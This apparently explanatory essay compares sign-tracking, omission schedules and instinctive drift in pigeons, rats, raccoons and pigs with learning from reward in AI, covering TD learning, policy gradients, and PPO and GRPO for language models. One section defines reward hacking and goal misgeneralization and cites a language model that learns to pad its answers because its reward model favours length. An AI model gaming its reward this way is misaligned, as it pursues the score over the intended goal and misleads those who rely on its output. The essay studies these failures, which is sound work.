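# What sign-tracking and instinctive drift in trained animals suggest about reward-trained AI

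## Classical conditioning, operant conditioning and temporal-difference learning

Sign-tracking and instinctive drift occur in animals trained with food. In sign-tracking, an animal approaches, pecks or gnaws whatever signals the food, even when it loses the food by doing so. Instinctive drift happens when an animal learns a task well and then reverts to innate feeding behaviour, which delays or prevents the reward. Psychologists reported both during the 1960s, and both were hard to reconcile with the view that reward can shape almost any behaviour.

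Software that learns from reward sometimes fails in ways that resemble the failures of trained animals. A raccoon that has learned to trade a coin for food may become unable to let go of the coin. A game-playing program that was rewarded for reaching a coin may, once the coin has moved, run past it to the place where coins used to be. Both learners pursue something that accompanied the reward and miss the reward itself. The resemblance could be shallow, because an animal brings instincts and several learning systems to its task, while a program has only what its designers and its training gave it. Whether one failure is evidence about the other depends on what kind of learning produced each. Classical conditioning, operant conditioning and temporal-difference learning are different things, though people often confuse them.

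### Two kinds of conditioning

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conditioning by whether the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour. In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, the outcome arrives whatever the animal does. If food repeatedly follows the ticking of a metronome, a dog comes to salivate at the metronome, which has become a conditioned stimulus, a once neutral signal that now predicts reward. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the animal has to act to get the outcome. For example, a rat gets a pellet only if it presses a lever. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, treat this contingency as the only difference between the two kinds, and add that virtually every conditioning situation involves both.

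These definitions describe procedures that an experimenter arranges, not what happens in the animal. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to establish the study of operant behaviour, thought that the two procedures engaged independent processes, and that classical conditioning mattered mainly for glands and smooth muscle. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, object that Skinner treated a difference in procedure as a difference in process.

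An operant response always happens in the presence of some sights and sounds. If S stands for these, R for the response and O for the outcome, every rewarded response produces the sequence S, R, O, so S comes before O. A rat that presses a lever for food sees the lever just before the food each time, so the procedure also teaches the rat that the lever predicts food, whether or not anyone intended it. Some experimenters tried to avoid this by having rats push a single rod to the left or right, but the rat still sees a different view of the chamber with each direction. Operant training without any opportunity for classical learning may be impossible.

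Conversely, classical learning can evidently produce and sustain a response that operant learning would discourage. In an omission schedule, making the response cancels the reward, so the reward cannot have strengthened the response. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating over 800 trials even though food was withheld whenever she salivated.

Classical and operant conditioning also affect each other. In an early experiment by Estes, described by Lewon and Domjan, rats first heard a tone before food in a chamber that had no lever. Later they learned to press a lever for food. When the tone sounded during a test in which pressing earned nothing, the rats pressed more, even though the tone had never been linked to the lever in training. So knowing that a trainer used an operant procedure is not enough to tell which kind of learning produced an odd behaviour.

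### Learning from errors of prediction

On the leading account, surprise drives learning. The classic evidence is blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. If a tone already reliably predicts food, and the experimenter adds a light to the tone and gives the same food, the animal learns little or nothing about the light, although light and food occur together. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit this finding with ruling out closeness in time as a sufficient cause of learning.

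Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a rule in 1972. Each signal *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the predicted reward *r̂* on a trial is the sum of the weights of the signals present:

*r̂* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Δ*w*ᵢ = *η* *x*ᵢ (*r* − *r̂*)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it is absent, *r* is the reward received, and *η* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This rule accounts for blocking because the tone's weight is already near 1, so the prediction is near 1, the error is near 0, and the light's weight barely changes. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* works through a less obvious consequence. If two signals are trained separately until each has a weight of about 1, then presented together with a single reward, the prediction is about 2 and the reward is 1. The error is therefore about −1, and both weights should fall even though food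 came on every trial. Animals do respond less to each signal after this treatment.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores the timing within it, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning. In Pavlov's laboratory, a dog that already salivated to a metronome saw a black square, then heard the metronome, and got no food. Within ten such trials the dog salivated at the square, although food had never followed it.

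Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with this by predicting all the reward still to come. Let *V*(*s*) be the predicted future reward in state *s*, where a state is simply the situation at one moment. When the learner moves from *s* to the next state *s′* and receives reward *r*, it computes an error *δ* and corrects its prediction:

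*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *ηδ*

Here *δ* is the reward prediction error, and the discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The new term, *γV*(*s′*), lets the learner correct an earlier guess towards a later one without waiting for the reward. If *γ* is 0, that term vanishes, and when the prediction is a weighted sum of signals, the TD rule becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

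In a simple example of the rule, a light comes on, a sound follows, and then a reward of 1 arrives. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (*γ* = 1), and the values of the light and the sound both start at 0.

| Trial | Error at the light | New value of the light | Error at the sound | New value of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
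| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the light gains no value, because the sound that follows it has none yet. From the second trial on, the light gains value from the sound, and with more trials both values approach 1. If the Rescorla-Wagner rule is instead applied to the same events as a compound of light and sound, each signal's value reaches 0.5 after one trial and stays there, since together they already predict the full reward.

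The TD rule explains second-order conditioning without an extra assumption. Suppose a new picture comes before the trained sound and the reward is left out. The error at the picture is 0 + 0.875 − 0, and the picture's value rises to about 0.44. *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* counts this among the notable successes of TD models. According to *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, the elevated value is transient in the model, and after many such pairings animals come to treat the new signal as a sign that food will not arrive. Under the TD rule, a signal that stops leading to reward loses its value as long as the learner keeps learning, so a lasting attachment to the signal needs some further explanation.

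Recordings from the brain also support the TD rule. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague found that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques, depending on the experiment, fired more at an unexpected reward or a signal of reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. *δ* behaves in almost the same way. Dudhabhate and Costa call this one of the most replicated results in neuroscience, but they note that many dopamine neurons do not follow the pattern, and that dopamine release can ramp up as an animal nears a reward it fully predicts, which the simplest version of TD does not allow. TD learning is a good first model of one signal in the brain, but not a complete theory of how animals learn.

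### From prediction to action

TD learning is a prediction algorithm rather than a third kind of conditioning. Conditioning, as defined above, is learning under a certain relation between events. TD learning is one computation a learner might carry out on those events, and it can be part of a model of either kind of conditioning.

In a model of classical conditioning, *V* stands for the reward that the animal expects when the signal appears. The modeller must add an assumption about how this expectation affects behaviour. Rescorla and Wagner assumed only that a larger expected reward makes the response stronger or more likely. The equations don't specify whether that response is pecking, licking or salivating.

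In a model of operant conditioning, the learner has to choose between actions, and *V* alone is not enough for that. Murphy (2025) makes this point in *Reinforcement Learning* when introducing the Q function, which assigns a value to each action in each state. A learner with Q values can pick the action with the highest value. A TD rule of the same form as the one above can update those values.

Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly, the policy being the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers inside the program and *π*(*a*|*s*) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*, the basic policy-gradient update is

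Δ*θ* = *η* (*R* − *b*) ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*)

The last factor is the direction to adjust *θ* to make the action just taken more likely. *R* is the reward that followed, and *b* is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The update makes the action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference. The method doesn't need to store values for states or actions, but it learns slowly if the estimates are noisy.

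Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. The critic is a value function, which the program typically learns by TD. The actor is the policy, and the critic's error replaces *R* − *b*. Suppose that, after the three trials in the table, the learner discovers a lever that switches on the light. If the situation before the press had a value of 0, the error on pressing is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and pressing becomes more likely before any reward has come. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, a signal of reward that the learner will work to obtain for its own sake. Dayan and colleagues cite the finding that animals also learn to press a lever to illuminate a light previously paired with food, even when no food comes during the pressing. This mechanism lets a learner make progress towards distant rewards, but it also gives the learner a reason to pursue the signal of reward for as long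 as the signal's value lasts.

In model-based control, the learner knows what its actions lead to and searches ahead for a good result, while in model-free control it relies on stored values or a ready-made tendency to act. Dayan and colleagues identify model-based control with what psychologists call goal-directed action, and model-free control with habit. Experimenters can tell the two apart by changing the value of the reward. A rat that presses a lever because it expects pellets will stop once it has eaten its fill of them, but a rat that presses from habit will carry on for a while because it has not yet updated the stored value of pressing. According to Dayan and colleagues, search has the advantage early in training because it makes better use of scarce experience, and habit takes over later because long calculations accumulate errors.

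A habit can look like a Pavlovian response, but the two have different origins. An animal forms a habit of pressing a lever because pressing was rewarded. A Pavlovian response, such as salivating, has a largely fixed form, and the prediction of reward triggers it regardless of what the response leads to.

### How a language model learns from text and from reward

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a very large body of text and adjusts the network at each position to give a higher probability to the token that came next. As in classical conditioning, what comes next doesn't depend on the learner's response, but pretraining contains no reward.

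Reward enters at a later stage, when the model writes answers to prompts and each answer receives a score. Some scores come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. Others come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. The score depends on what the model wrote, so the contingency is operant. A policy-gradient method then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because a model can overfit to the score, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before this stage.

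Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, normally trains a critic alongside the policy. Murphy notes that this takes about twice the time and memory for a large language model, and several recent methods omit the critic. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and the group's average score is the baseline. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the baseline is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, giving about +1.7 and −0.6, and then applies each answer's result to every token in that answer.

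Nothing in GRPO corresponds to the sound passing value back to the light. GRPO does not train a model to predict reward from a half-finished answer, so an argument based on how signals gain value under TD learning does not carry over to a model trained this way. The argument applies better when developers do train a critic to make such predictions. GRPO could still favour irrelevant features, because a single update reinforces padding and slips in a successful answer as much as the steps that made it succeed. Over many samples these accidental gains should tend to cancel, but with few samples some of them may persist.

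### Proxy attachment, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

In proxy attachment, a learner keeps pursuing something that accompanied reward in training after that thing has stopped serving the intended goal. The term describes the behaviour without specifying its cause. Machine-learning researchers have two narrower, easily confused terms for unintended behaviour in trained systems.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal that fitted the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two preconditions: the training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. Meeting both does not guarantee the failure, which also depends on which goal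 is easier for the system to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this often to be the proxy, because it may rest on simpler features or yield reward more frequently.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to systems that do not learn from reward. It also requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. An agent that gets stuck in a corner because experimenters have turned its view upside down has lost that capability, so its failure does not count as goal misgeneralization. "Goal" here is a summary of behaviour, and the definition does not assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything.

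In reward hacking, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour itself earns reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and distinguishes flawed scoring from bugs or gaps in the environment that let the agent skip the challenge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition, under which a reward and its proxy are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one that scores strictly higher on the proxy scores strictly lower on the true reward.

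One can usually tell the two failures apart by how the training reward would score the behaviour. A system that hacks its reward scores well, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly, as Langosco and colleagues stress, because it is pursuing something else. Developers can address reward hacking with a better reward or a tighter environment, and goal misgeneralization with more varied training or a learner with different inductive biases. A single system can suffer from both, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, if developers specify the goal imperfectly and what the system learns also generalizes badly.

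Neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralization, in the narrow sense, describes the drifting animal. Its behaviour isn't reward hacking because clutching the coin earns no food; only depositing it does. Goal misgeneralization requires a change of setting, such as the moved coin in the game, where the program also receives no further training. The animal's coin, box and food stay the same and training continues, yet its behaviour gets worse, even though every delay still postpones the meal. A learner that updated its values by the TD rule and chose its actions by those values should improve under these conditions.

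## Animals that approach and peck the signal for food

Until the late 1960s, experimenters usually taught a pigeon to peck by shaping. They gave it grain for any movement towards a key (a small disc on the chamber wall that can light up), then only for coming closer, and finally only for pecking. In an experiment published in 1968, Brown and Jenkins tested whether pigeons would start pecking without this training. The key lit up for several seconds, and as the light ended, a feeder below it delivered grain whether or not the bird had pecked. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key during two sessions of 80 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins named the effect autoshaping. The finding was awkward because psychologists had treated the pigeon's peck as a model operant response, yet pairing a light with food was enough to produce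 it.

The argument depends on the first peck, because reward could not have produced it. In the main procedure, a peck also switched off the light and brought the grain at once, so reward could have strengthened every later peck. Brown and Jenkins therefore compared how soon the first peck occurred under different arrangements of light and grain. Pecking did not reliably appear when the grain came before the light, or when the two came at unrelated times.

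It is less certain how much getting the grain sooner contributed to the later pecking. Brown and Jenkins also trained twelve birds whose pecks changed nothing, and seven of them pecked very little or not at all, according to Wasserman (1973) in *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck*. But in *Temporal factors influencing the acquisition and maintenance of an autoshaped keypeck*, Terrace, Gibbon and colleagues found that virtually all of their pigeons pecked, even though pecking had no consequence. Their birds needed fewer trials before the first peck when there was more time between lights.

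Pigeons start pecking a lit key when the light predicts food, and merely pairing the two is not enough. *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons* (Wessells, 1974) describes an experiment in which Gamzu and Williams gave pigeons food with a probability of 0.03 in every second, whether or not the key was lit. Food came with about one light in four, but it was just as likely without the light, and the birds did not start pecking. Other pigeons got food equally often with the light but never between lights, and they pecked at high rates. When the experimenters began giving these birds food between lights too, pecking soon declined. Food still followed some of their pecks, so the pecking should have continued if accidental reward had been sustaining it.

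The form of the peck also depends on what the light predicts. Jenkins and Moore, whose work Wessells also reviews, found that pigeons struck a light that signalled grain with short, forceful pecks, often with the beak wide open. They pecked more slowly at a light that signalled water, and made licking and swallowing movements. Birds that were both hungry and thirsty and saw both lights in the same session still tended to show this difference, so hunger or thirst cannot explain it. The pigeons treated the light much as they would have treated the grain or water itself, as one would expect of a Pavlovian response. By 1974 experimenters had also reported autoshaping in squirrel monkeys, dogs, rats, quail, chickens and fish.

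Autoshaping works best when the signal is in a definite place. Wasserman trained six pigeons in a chamber that was dark except when the key or the feeder lit up, so the key's light brightened the whole chamber. Only one bird pecked the key in the first week, and only rarely. After Wasserman turned on a lamp in the chamber, the other five began pecking within two sessions. The automatic counter missed most of the pecks by two of these birds, because one kept hitting the plastic rim around the key and the other stopped just short of the key.

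### When a peck cancels the food

Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, tested whether pigeons would keep pecking a lit key if pecking prevented them from getting food. The key lit up for six seconds. Grain followed if the pigeon did not peck, but a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Psychologists call this an omission schedule, or negative automaintenance. Ten pigeons were trained on it from the start. All ten began to peck, though at very different rates, and nine continued. Other birds had first received food for pecking. After moving to the omission schedule, they pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials. Only one bird obtained over 90 per cent of the food, according to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*.

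Williams and Williams ran three more experiments. One controlled for two simpler explanations, that the birds were carrying over a pecking habit from elsewhere and that any change in the lighting would make them peck. In another, the researchers added a second key that the birds could peck without losing anything, and switched the roles of the two keys several times. Pigeons that could not stop pecking altogether could still shift their pecks to the harmless key. The last experiment also included a key that stayed lit between trials, when no food came. Lesaint and colleagues assume that such a light loses value because the bird keeps seeing it without being fed.

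The harmless key makes it hard to argue that the pigeons simply failed to notice what pecking did. They could direct their pecks to a key where pecking had no penalty, but they found it difficult to refrain from pecking altogether.

This is as hard to explain by operant learning as the behavior of Vicki, the dog that kept salivating even though it lost food by doing so. The pigeon gets grain only after six seconds of doing something other than pecking, so if it learned only from the results of its actions, it should peck less and less.

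Classical learning can explain why the pecking lasts and why it tends to be intermittent. Whenever the bird holds back, food follows the light, so the light still signals food and can trigger another peck. If the bird pecked on every trial, food would never follow the light, and the light would lose its value as a signal. Pecking would then fade until the bird had collected enough grain for the light to recover. The schedule can thus keep a pigeon pecking on some trials but not others, even if the bird never learns that pecking prevents food. To test whether it does learn this, an experimenter has to separate the effect of losing food for pecking from the effect of food following the light less often.

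### How far the penalty works

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (1972), Schwartz and Williams separated the effect of a signal for food from the effect of losing food by pecking it. They gave eight pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecks made no difference, and each bird got grain as often as it did on red trials, so both colours signalled food equally well. All eight birds pecked substantially more at white, and they preferred white when both keys lit up together. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour changed to match. The pigeons had learned which colour cancelled the grain when pecked, but they still pecked it.

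Schwartz and Williams timed the pecks in a companion experiment, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972). When pecking cancelled the food, almost all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. When pigeons pecked to earn food on ordinary schedules, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long. A bird's first pecks were short under any procedure. Rewarding pecks selectively by duration could change how often long pecks occurred, but not how often short ones did. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and are triggered directly by food delivery, while long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, a penalty could remove the long pecks and leave the short ones largely unchanged.

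Other researchers looked for a hidden reward that might be maintaining the pecks. The most obvious candidate was the darkening of the key. On trials without a peck, the key light goes off just as the grain arrives, so the bird might come to value the darkening as a conditioned reinforcer. In the original procedure a peck also turned the light off, so the bird would then get a small reward for each peck even though it lost the grain.

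In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), Schwartz tested this idea on four untrained pigeons. The key stayed lit while the birds ate and went dark when the food was taken away, so the light going off should have been unpleasant, if anything. For two of the birds, a peck still turned off the light. For the other two, the light stayed on for its full six seconds whatever they did. All four kept pecking, on 47 to 66 per cent of trials, and so lost about half to two-thirds of their food. The two birds that could not turn off the light pecked more than the two that could.

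In a 1974 experiment with twelve pigeons, by contrast, seven never developed pecking when a peck cancelled the food. For four of the five that did, the experimenters changed the procedure so that a peck no longer turned the light off immediately, and three of the four stopped pecking. The fifth bird stopped when, on trials without a peck, the light no longer went off just as food arrived. The experimenters concluded that the light going off had been rewarding the pecks.

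These results are hard to reconcile with Schwartz's, but neither experiment is conclusive. Schwartz kept the light on during the meal, which may have made it a stronger signal of food and hidden the effect of losing a small reward. In the 1974 experiment, the gap between the end of the light and the food may have weakened the light as a signal, in which case a purely classical account would predict that the fifth bird would stop too. Each conclusion depends on four or five birds.

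Later evidence made the original effect look weaker still. In one experiment, six of eight birds eventually almost stopped pecking under omission. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), Sanabria and colleagues gave twelve pigeons 17 to 27 sessions of omission. Some birds had already been through 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary light-food pairings, some had been through 168 to 237, and others had learned to peck for food. In all these conditions, pecking fell to an average of 1.3 responses a minute. If a light lasts six seconds, that is about one peck in every eight trials. Sanabria and colleagues estimated that the birds' final rates were close to what one would expect without any conditioning.

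| Experiment | Pigeons | What a peck did to the light | Pecking under omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Williams | 13 | Turned it off at once | Continued in most birds, at widely varying rates |
| Schwartz, first pair | 2 | Turned it off at once | 47 and 50 per cent of trials |
| Schwartz, second pair | 2 | Nothing; the light lasted its full six seconds | 65 and 66 per cent of trials |
| Sanabria and colleagues | 12 | Nothing; the light lasted a fixed time | 1.3 responses a minute |

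Whether the key goes dark after a peck cannot by itself explain the disagreement. The key stayed lit for the birds that pecked most in Schwartz's experiment, but also for the birds in the 2006 experiment, which hardly pecked at all. The experiments also differed in the birds' previous training, the timing of light and food, and the way pecks were counted. Williams and Williams could record at most one peck per trial, because a peck ended the trial, while a bird whose key stayed lit could peck several times. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two laboratories may have had different proportions of birds drawn to the light and birds drawn to the feeder. That would explain a great deal, but they chose their model's settings by hand to reproduce the overall pattern, so the fit shows only that the explanation is possible.

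### What the automatic counters miss

Almost all of these results are counts of contacts with a switch. An animal can keep responding to the signal without closing the switch, and under an omission schedule it has good reason to, because it loses food only when a contact is recorded.

In *Topographical variations in behavior during autoshaping, automaintenance, and omission training*, Eldridge (1987) tracked the head movements of three pigeons on film. During omission training the birds pecked less but continued to lean towards the key, which a record of pecks alone would have missed.

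In experiments with rats, the signal is usually a lever that slides into the chamber for several seconds before food arrives. Many rats approach the lever, sniff it and bite it, although the food comes whether or not they touch it. In *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience* (2016), Chang and Smith trained ten rats this way with sugar solution. They then put five of them on an omission schedule, in which pressing the lever cancelled the sugar. Each of the other five was paired with a rat in the omission group and received sugar on the same trials as that rat, whether or not it pressed the lever itself.

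Over twelve sessions, lever presses fell by 71 per cent in the omission group and by 22 per cent in the comparison group. But when Chang and Smith scored the videos for all behaviour directed at the lever, it had fallen by about the same amount in both groups, 41 per cent and 40 per cent. The penalty had changed the kind of behaviour more than the amount. Bites fell from 77 to 17 per cent of the omission group's responses, while sniffs rose from none to 27 per cent and turns towards the lever from 5 to 25 per cent. The rats did not switch to waiting at the food cup, where they spent only about an eighth of the time that the lever was out.

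The figures of 41 and 40 per cent could be close partly by luck, since each group had five rats. If rats would also keep sniffing a lever that had stopped predicting food altogether, the sniffing might be just a leftover habit.

*Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics* (Townsend and Smith, 2025) reports an experiment with forty rats. In each of twelve training sessions, one lever came out 25 times, for ten seconds each time, and was followed by a food pellet. A second lever came out as often without food. Twenty rats then had five sessions of omission, and the other twenty had five sessions of extinction, in which neither lever led to food. A scorer who did not know each rat's group coded its behaviour from video, second by second, on ten trials of each session examined.

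Lever presses fell in much the same way in both groups, so the difference between the two procedures showed up only in the videos. After extinction, the rats had largely abandoned the lever and spent the ten seconds of each presentation grooming, turning away or doing other things. Under omission, most rats still directed at least 80 per cent of their scored behaviour at the lever. They bit and grabbed it less, and sniffed it, faced it or touched it lightly more often. The equipment recorded a press only when a rat pushed with a force of 25 grams, so a rat could do all of these things and keep its pellet.

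The rats lost interest in the lever under extinction, when it no longer predicted food, but kept engaging with it under omission, when it still predicted food whenever they refrained from pressing. This difference counts against the idea of a leftover habit. Even before the penalty began, lever presses were a poor measure of the rats' engagement with the lever, because some rats that bit and grabbed it vigorously rarely moved it far enough to register. A standard index based on presses and visits to the food cup put many of them in an intermediate category, although nearly everything they did was directed at the lever.

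The videos may help to reconcile the pigeon experiments, since a bird that has almost stopped pecking the key could still be approaching it on every trial. Sanabria and colleagues showed that the penalty can nearly eliminate pecks on the key, but not that it eliminates the attraction to the light. More generally, if a trainer penalises one recorded behaviour and it becomes less frequent, the learner may have lost interest in the signal or found a related behaviour that carries no penalty.

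One difficulty with this reconciliation is that the rats were never penalized for approaching and sniffing the lever. Chang and Smith point this out and say they do not know how approach would respond to a penalty of its own. Operant learning could even have encouraged this behavior, because a rat that sniffed the lever without pressing it then received food.

Wessells (1974), in *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, had already penalised approach in two pigeons that pecked reliably. If a bird moved into the quarter of the chamber nearest the key while the light was on, he turned off the light and withheld the grain. Both birds completely stopped approaching the key. When the light came on, they went to the other side of the front wall and paced there. They were not penalised for looking at the key, and now and then they stopped to do so.

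Wessells also concluded that the original omission schedule might sustain pecking indirectly by rewarding approach, since a pigeon that feeds normally has always had to approach a thing before pecking it. Pigeons on that schedule approached the key on virtually every trial and were fed whenever they did so without pecking. To test the link, Wessells showed three pigeons a green or a white light as soon as they approached the key. They had previously been fed after approaching the green light but never after approaching the white one. All three pecked at the green light from its first appearance and almost never at the white one. But only the green light had ever come before food, so classical conditioning would predict the same result.

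Autoshaping is a strong effect that occurs in many species, provided that the signal has a definite location and predicts the food. Pecking that continues even when it loses the animal food is also real, but much less dependable. Some pigeons lost two-thirds of the available meals this way, while others almost stopped pecking, and no group had more than thirteen birds. Rats and guinea pigs also touched the signal much less when contact was penalised. Most animals therefore learn that the response loses them food and reduce it, though they don't necessarily lose interest in the signal. The evidence that animals would keep approaching the signal if approach itself were penalised is weak, and the only direct test described here, on two pigeons, went against it.

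## Trained animals that return to innate feeding behaviour

Pigeons and rats that lost food by pecking a key or pressing a lever mostly learned to do it less. Two professional trainers, Keller and Marian Breland, had already described animals that instead performed a rewarded task well at first, then worse the longer they practised. In 1947 the Brelands, former graduate students of Skinner's, founded Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that used operant conditioning to train animals for zoos, shop displays, fairs and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reported a series of failures that nothing in the Brelands' behaviourist background had led them to expect.

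### The Brelands' five cases

In the mildest case, chickens only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to earn food. More than half began scratching vigorously at the platform, and they scratched more persistently as the Brelands lengthened the wait. About another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The scratching took effort but lost the birds no food, because only their weight on the platform counted. The Brelands turned this behaviour into an exhibit in which a chicken pulled a loop to start a tune and then "danced" until the feeder operated. A bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day.

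The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but when they introduced the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. The Brelands then required two coins for each reward, and the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, yet it got worse over time, and the Brelands had to abandon the display.

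Other chickens pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule, which rolled down a slide. One or two pecks then knocked the capsule out to a spectator, and the chicken got food. Most birds soon mastered this, but about a fifth failed. After a few successes they began to grab the capsules, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, which earned no food. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. The birds had pecked stationary capsules off the slide without difficulty, and the trouble almost always began when the capsules started to roll.

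In a fourth display, a chicken pulled a loop that swung a small bat at a ball. If the ball reached the back fence of a miniature baseball field, a feeder at the far end of the bird's cage delivered food. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field, chased the ball and pecked it in every direction. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it had never earned them food.

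The pigs had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for each reward. At first a pig ran eagerly between the coins and the bank, but over weeks or months it slowed down. It might still run to each coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the behaviour grew stronger. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. The same thing happened with pig after pig.

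The Brelands recognised these actions as each species' ways of finding or preparing food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat, and hammer seed pods and insects. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can strip the shell from a crayfish, and pigs root in the soil. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, which they summed up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". Laziness could not explain it, since the innate actions took more effort than the trained ones.

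The Brelands blamed three assumptions that they thought behaviourists had tacitly made: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well. Some behaviourists, including Skinner at first, took the paper as a rejection of operant conditioning. Marian Breland denied this in a 2001 interview posted online by CattleDog Publishing. The later record of the Brelands' company supports her, since it trained over 15,000 animals in its 47 years.

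### How much of this was drift

Only the pigs clearly show drift in the strict sense, a gradual decline in performance while the task stays the same. The raccoon's trouble began as soon as the box appeared and increased when the Brelands required a second coin, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of a harder task. The capsule chickens' behaviour changed when the capsules began to roll. The baseball chickens' behaviour changed when the cage came off. This is the only case with a new setting, which goal misgeneralization requires, but the parallel is still loose because training had not taught the chickens to chase balls.

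The Brelands gave few numbers. They chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures, so the examples cannot show how often trained animals drift. They reported proportions only for the chickens, described a single raccoon, and did not say how many pigs they had trained. They also ran no comparison groups, such as pigs that carried coins for weeks without any link to food, which would have shown whether prolonged handling alone produces rooting. The figures for the capsule chickens are somewhat unclear. The Brelands said both that about a fifth failed and that most began grabbing and shaking once the capsules rolled, so presumably many birds later stopped doing this.

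### Accidental reward

The Brelands conceded that the dancing chicken might be an example of what Skinner called superstition. In 1948 Skinner gave hungry pigeons grain every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing, and reported that nearly every bird developed a ritual, such as turning or swinging its head. He proposed that a bird happened to be doing something when the grain arrived and therefore did it more, which made another coincidence more likely.

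If coincidence selects the behaviour, different animals should end up doing different things, but more than half of the chickens scratched. Later experiments on pigeons also found more uniformity than Skinner had. In Timberlake and Lucas (1985), *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, four pigeons received grain every 15 seconds for 20 days. From the first two sessions on, they behaved almost identically, stepping from side to side along the wall that held the feeder, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. When Timberlake and Lucas put the feeder in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, pigeons circled it instead, much as they do when they look for food on the ground.

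Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, had found a result even harder to reconcile with Skinner's account. They gave four pigeons grain regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. During the first few sessions, three of the birds usually had their heads in the feeder opening when the grain came. On Skinner's account, accidental reward should have strengthened this habit, but the birds abruptly dropped it and began pecking the wall around the feeder.

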